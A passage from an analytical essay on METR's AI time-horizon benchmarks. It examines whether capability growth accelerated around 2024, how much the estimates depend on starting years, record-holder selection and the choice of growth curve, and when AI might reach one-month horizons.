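When growth speeds up abruptly, $f'(C)$ is the same just before and just after the change. If ability suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, so do its square, its logarithm and the horizon in hours. Rescaling can turn a gradual acceleration into steady growth, but it can do the same to an abrupt one only if the scale bends at exactly the level of ability where the acceleration began. A sudden change in the benchmarks could produce such a bend. Lewis's case against the 2024 acceleration therefore depends on the argument about benchmarks, unless the acceleration was gradual. The scores are too noisy to show whether it was.

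EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a faster rise in the AECI, an index of benchmark scores at Anthropic. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions, so outsiders cannot easily judge the cause.

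## How much depends on the years and the growth curve chosen?

The starting year affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. On TH1.1, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for AI models from 2019 on, 131 days from 2023 on and 89 days from 2024 on. Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest. Replacing TH1 with TH1.1 shortened the doubling time by about a fifth when the starting year stayed at 2023 or 2024, while moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 on TH1.1 shortened it by 55%.

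Growth probably sped up by more than the difference between these figures, because the periods overlap. The trend line that starts in 2019 includes the AI models of 2024 and 2025, so growth before 2024 was slower than one doubling every 196 days.

### How few AI models each line rests on

METR fits its trend only to AI models that set a record when they came out. It counts 17 of these on TH1 and 11 on TH1.1. Two of the 11 are versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so the 89-day figure, which excludes models from 2023, is based on nine models at most.

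The standard error of a fitted growth rate depends on how far the points scatter around the line, how many there are and how long a period they cover:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

Here *s* is the typical scatter in doublings, *t* is each AI model's release date and $\bar{t}$ is the average date. The table assumes a scatter of half a doubling and evenly spaced releases. The last column covers two standard errors either way.

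| Starting year | AI models | Years covered | Doublings a year | Standard error | Range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 184 to 210 days |
| 2023 | 11 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.18 | 116 to 150 days |
| 2024 | 9 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.34 | 76 to 107 days |

The ranges don't overlap, so scatter of this size would not explain the differences. But the calculation assumes that the choice of starting years didn't depend on the data. A line that starts just after a pause will be steep, and there was a pause before 2024. On the TH1.1 tasks, the record rose only from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. The trend from 2024 on leaves out most of that pause and includes the climb that followed.

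Estimates for single years are less reliable, and differences between one year's rate and the next are mostly noise. For 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about three months in early work without the SWAA tasks, and 143 days with them. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives about 185 days for the same year. For 2025, it gives 135 days up to August, while the essay *METR Time Horizons* gives three months for the whole year.

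### Counting only record-holders

Claude Opus 4 doesn't count towards the trend because o3, which came out earlier, had a longer horizon. Using only record-holders makes sense for measuring the frontier, but it favours models whose horizons METR happened to overestimate, since an overestimate is more likely to be a record.

This would only shift the trend's level if it raised every point equally, but it steepens the slope if releases become more frequent, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Suppose several AI models have the same true horizon, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings (a factor of 1.5). On average, the highest of two measurements will be 0.34 doublings too high, and the highest of eight 0.85 too high. If developers released two such models in the first year of a trend and eight in the last, the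 record would rise by half a doubling without any progress. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, that would make the estimated doubling time about 8% too short. The true effect is probably smaller, because many errors affect all AI models alike and so don't raise one above the others.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this choice matters by repeating its analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. It also tried using the best score available on each day, and drawing straight lines between records so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

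METR's choice of which AI models to test can also affect the apparent trend. METR warns on its results page that its measurements are not a complete record of the most capable models. A version of the page from after May 2026 gave no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A gap like this can make progress at the frontier seem to pause and then jump.

### Four curves through the same points

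Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential trend because it fitted the 2019 to 2025 data well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while linear and hyperbolic growth in the horizon fitted poorly. They didn't try more flexible curves because they thought these would overfit data from 12 AI models.

A high R² doesn't rule out a change of pace. Suppose horizons double every eight months for four years, then every four months for the next two. A straight line fitted to the seven yearly values on a log scale has an R² of 0.97 and gives a doubling time of 6.2 months, which is wrong for both periods.

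In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss compared four curves using the Bayesian IRT model described earlier. With the linear curve, ability rises at a constant rate, so horizons grow exponentially. With the quadratic curve, ability rises at an increasing rate. A power law allows a constant or increasing rate, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. The linear curve gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The other three have no single doubling time because their growth rates change.

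Moss then calculated when each curve would reach horizons of one month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from forecasts of fully automated coding. The last column follows from the mean dates for these two horizons, which are about 10.6 doublings apart.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date | Average doubling time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
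| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 | 4.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 | 2.7 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 | 2.4 months |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | none |

The three curves that reach one month differ by only ten months there, but by two and a half years at the longer horizon.

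The definition of a month may matter as much as the curve. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, AI models' horizons would reach 167 hours, a working month, in about September 2027, a year before Moss's linear date. They would reach 730 hours, a calendar month, in mid-2028. Moss's dates aren't directly comparable with METR's because Moss doesn't say which kind of month is meant.

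### What an equal score means

Moss compared the curves using expected log predictive density with leave-one-out (ELPD-LOO). The idea is to leave out one result, fit the curve to the rest, and see what probability it gives to the omitted result. Like the log score described earlier, ELPD-LOO uses the logarithm of that probability. The score is the sum of these logarithms for all the results, and higher is better.

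The totals for the four curves differed by at most about six points. If each of TH1.1's more than 3,000 combinations of AI model and task counts as one result, the best curve assigned each actual result a probability only about 0.2% higher, on average, than the worst curve did.

This is a weak test of growth curves. When it leaves out GPT-5's result on one task, it keeps GPT-5's results on the other 227, which already show how capable GPT-5 is, so the growth curve adds almost nothing to the prediction. The curve matters a great deal when predicting the performance of an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

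Curves with equal scores can also differ in plausibility. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two curves after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better one of them predicted the data. If both predicted it equally well, the odds don't change, and choosing between the curves requires other arguments.

The argument for the linear curve is that it has the fewest parameters. Moss calls the quadratic somewhat arbitrary, but Kwa and colleagues expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually, because an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do every task human experts can would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Growth must slow down if computing power runs short, but METR says it has seen no levelling off, and without one, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The power law Moss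 fitted grows faster than an exponential, so the data don't support a slowdown under that curve either.

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate hardly differed from the date Moss had assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about it.

### Predicting later AI models

Epoch AI used a harder test that was closer to real forecasting. It fitted each of eight curves to the early data and predicted all the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main measure was the average error over the next six months. It ran this test on METR's time horizons on TH1.1, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML.

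On the first three, the best curve was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best.

This seems to contradict Moss, who found that METR's data couldn't distinguish exponential from faster growth. Much of the difference comes from the tests, since Epoch AI checked each curve against AI models that weren't used to fit it. That is the better test for a forecast, but it has far fewer data points, and the earliest fits used only four or five. The split also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose it in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. Its evidence that growth sped up is good, but the size of the speed-up is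 uncertain.

### The date of one-month AI

Kwa and colleagues made their own forecast of when AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours, and tested how sensitive it was. They changed the data at random 10,000 times for each source of error and recorded how the date moved. The sources were:

- which tasks, runs and AI models happened to be in the data
- noise in the human times
- ten combinations of task weights and penalties on the slope of the success curve

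The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Extrapolating from the 2024 to 2025 trend alone put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that estimate because it was based on seven frontier models.

The interval is narrow because random errors hardly change a six-year slope. It leaves out the possibility that the trend itself changes or that results on these tasks don't carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues say that these two possibilities account for most of their uncertainty. The interval is therefore useful for showing that the choice of tasks or weights hardly matters to the date, but not as a forecast to plan around.

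### Did the pace really change in 2024?

The main argument for a real change rests on reinforcement learning, in which a developer lets an AI model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to success. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers began using it around 2024 to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers also gave models more computing power to answer each question, and models began to write out their reasoning.

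*METR Time Horizons* argues that this boost is temporary. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but they can't keep up that pace once it uses a large share. The essay forecasts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Even so, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would have left horizons about ten times as long as seven-month doublings would have, putting AI two years ahead of the old trend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than to more research effort.

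Reasoning models alone don't quite explain the timing. On METR's original suite, the record rose from 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 29 minutes for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, doubling every 98 days. Neither is a reasoning model. Either ordinary models were already improving fast, or the gains came from training models to act, which may have started before the first reasoning models came out.

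The other possibility is that there has been one long trend all along, with noise around it. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people look hardest at whichever model stands out. If each of 12 AI models had a 0.6% chance of such a result, there would be a 7% chance of at least one. Kwa and colleagues therefore recommended testing for a change of slope directly, for example by fitting a line with a bend:

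$$\log_2 h = a + b\,t + c \cdot \max(0,\; t - t_0)$$

Here $t_0$ is the date of the bend and *c* is the change in doublings per year. If *c* is clearly above zero, growth sped up. An analyst who picks $t_0$ by looking at the chart needs stronger evidence than usual, because some date will nearly always seem to fit.

Noise may also have raised the newest points. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noted that the 80% horizons look straighter than the 50% ones, and one suggested that growth at 80% had already returned to its earlier rate after o3. That would fit the essay's prediction, but the 80% horizons of recent models are too uncertain to confirm or rule this out.

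Finally, the acceleration could come from a change in what the tasks measure. There is only weak evidence that the nearly flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found, or the switch from SWAA to HCAST tasks, explains the acceleration in METR's horizons. This explanation is harder to rule out for the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the new benchmarks of 2024 may have favoured reasoning models.

*WeirdML time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, reports that horizons on this benchmark rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). That is close to METR's 4.3 months from 2023 on, so the lack of acceleration on WeirdML doesn't mean that progress there was slow. However, language models predicted the human times, and Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little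 to detect acceleration reliably.

### The AI models released since

If growth since 2024 had only been making up for the earlier pause, it should have slowed once horizons returned to the long-run trend. The trend in the table starts at GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and doubles every 196 days. The measured horizons are from TH1.1, except the last, roughly 40 hours, which Kinniment and colleagues reported on TH2.

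| AI model | Date | Horizon at 196 days per doubling | Measured horizon | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 6.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 29 minutes | 5 minutes | −2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 80 minutes | 60 minutes | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.4 hours | 3.6 hours | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.5 hours | 5.3 hours | +0.6 |
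| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.6 hours | 12 hours | +1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | 12.6 hours | about 40 hours | +1.7 |

Horizons caught up with the long-run trend during 2025 and then continued to grow faster than it, which is difficult to explain as a recovery from a pause. An error in GPT-2's horizon would move all the differences from the trend up or down together, but it wouldn't remove the rise after GPT-4o.

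The size of the acceleration still depends on where the bend is. If it is at GPT-4o, the doubling time fell from 265 days to 103, making the pace 2.6 times as fast. If it is at the first GPT-4, the doubling time fell from 222 days to 143, making the pace 1.6 times as fast. The claim that AI progress sped up around 2024 is therefore better supported than any particular estimate of how much it sped up.

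The newest results don't settle which recent rate is right. Starting from Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 293 minutes, the three rates from the start of this section give horizons of 18, 34 and 84 hours a year later. The reported 40 hours is closest to the 131-day rate, but the true value could be 20 hours, which would fit the slowest rate, or 80, which would fit the fastest. In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Forecasts have also erred in the other direction. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours on the task suite used then.

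There is also no sign yet of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November 2026, almost the same as the essay's 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025.

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic in which METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Kwa and colleagues had expected faster progress once horizons reached tens of hours, because AI would then do a substantial share of AI research.

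The published horizons don't show a doubling of pace. If horizons had doubled about every 65 days since Opus 4.5, twice the pace of one doubling every 131 days, they would have passed 200 hours by November 2026. The assessment and the published horizons can both be right, because the assessment covers one company and uses a different measure. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so the case for a second acceleration is weaker than the case for the first.

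The 2026 results make the original forecast for one-month AI, meaning a horizon of 167 hours, look too late. That horizon is just over two doublings from 40 hours. AI would reach it in about July 2027 if each doubling took 3.6 months, and by the end of 2027 even at the old rate of 196 days per doubling. If the true horizon is only 20 hours, the old rate would give mid-2028, which is the early end of the interval that Kwa and colleagues published.
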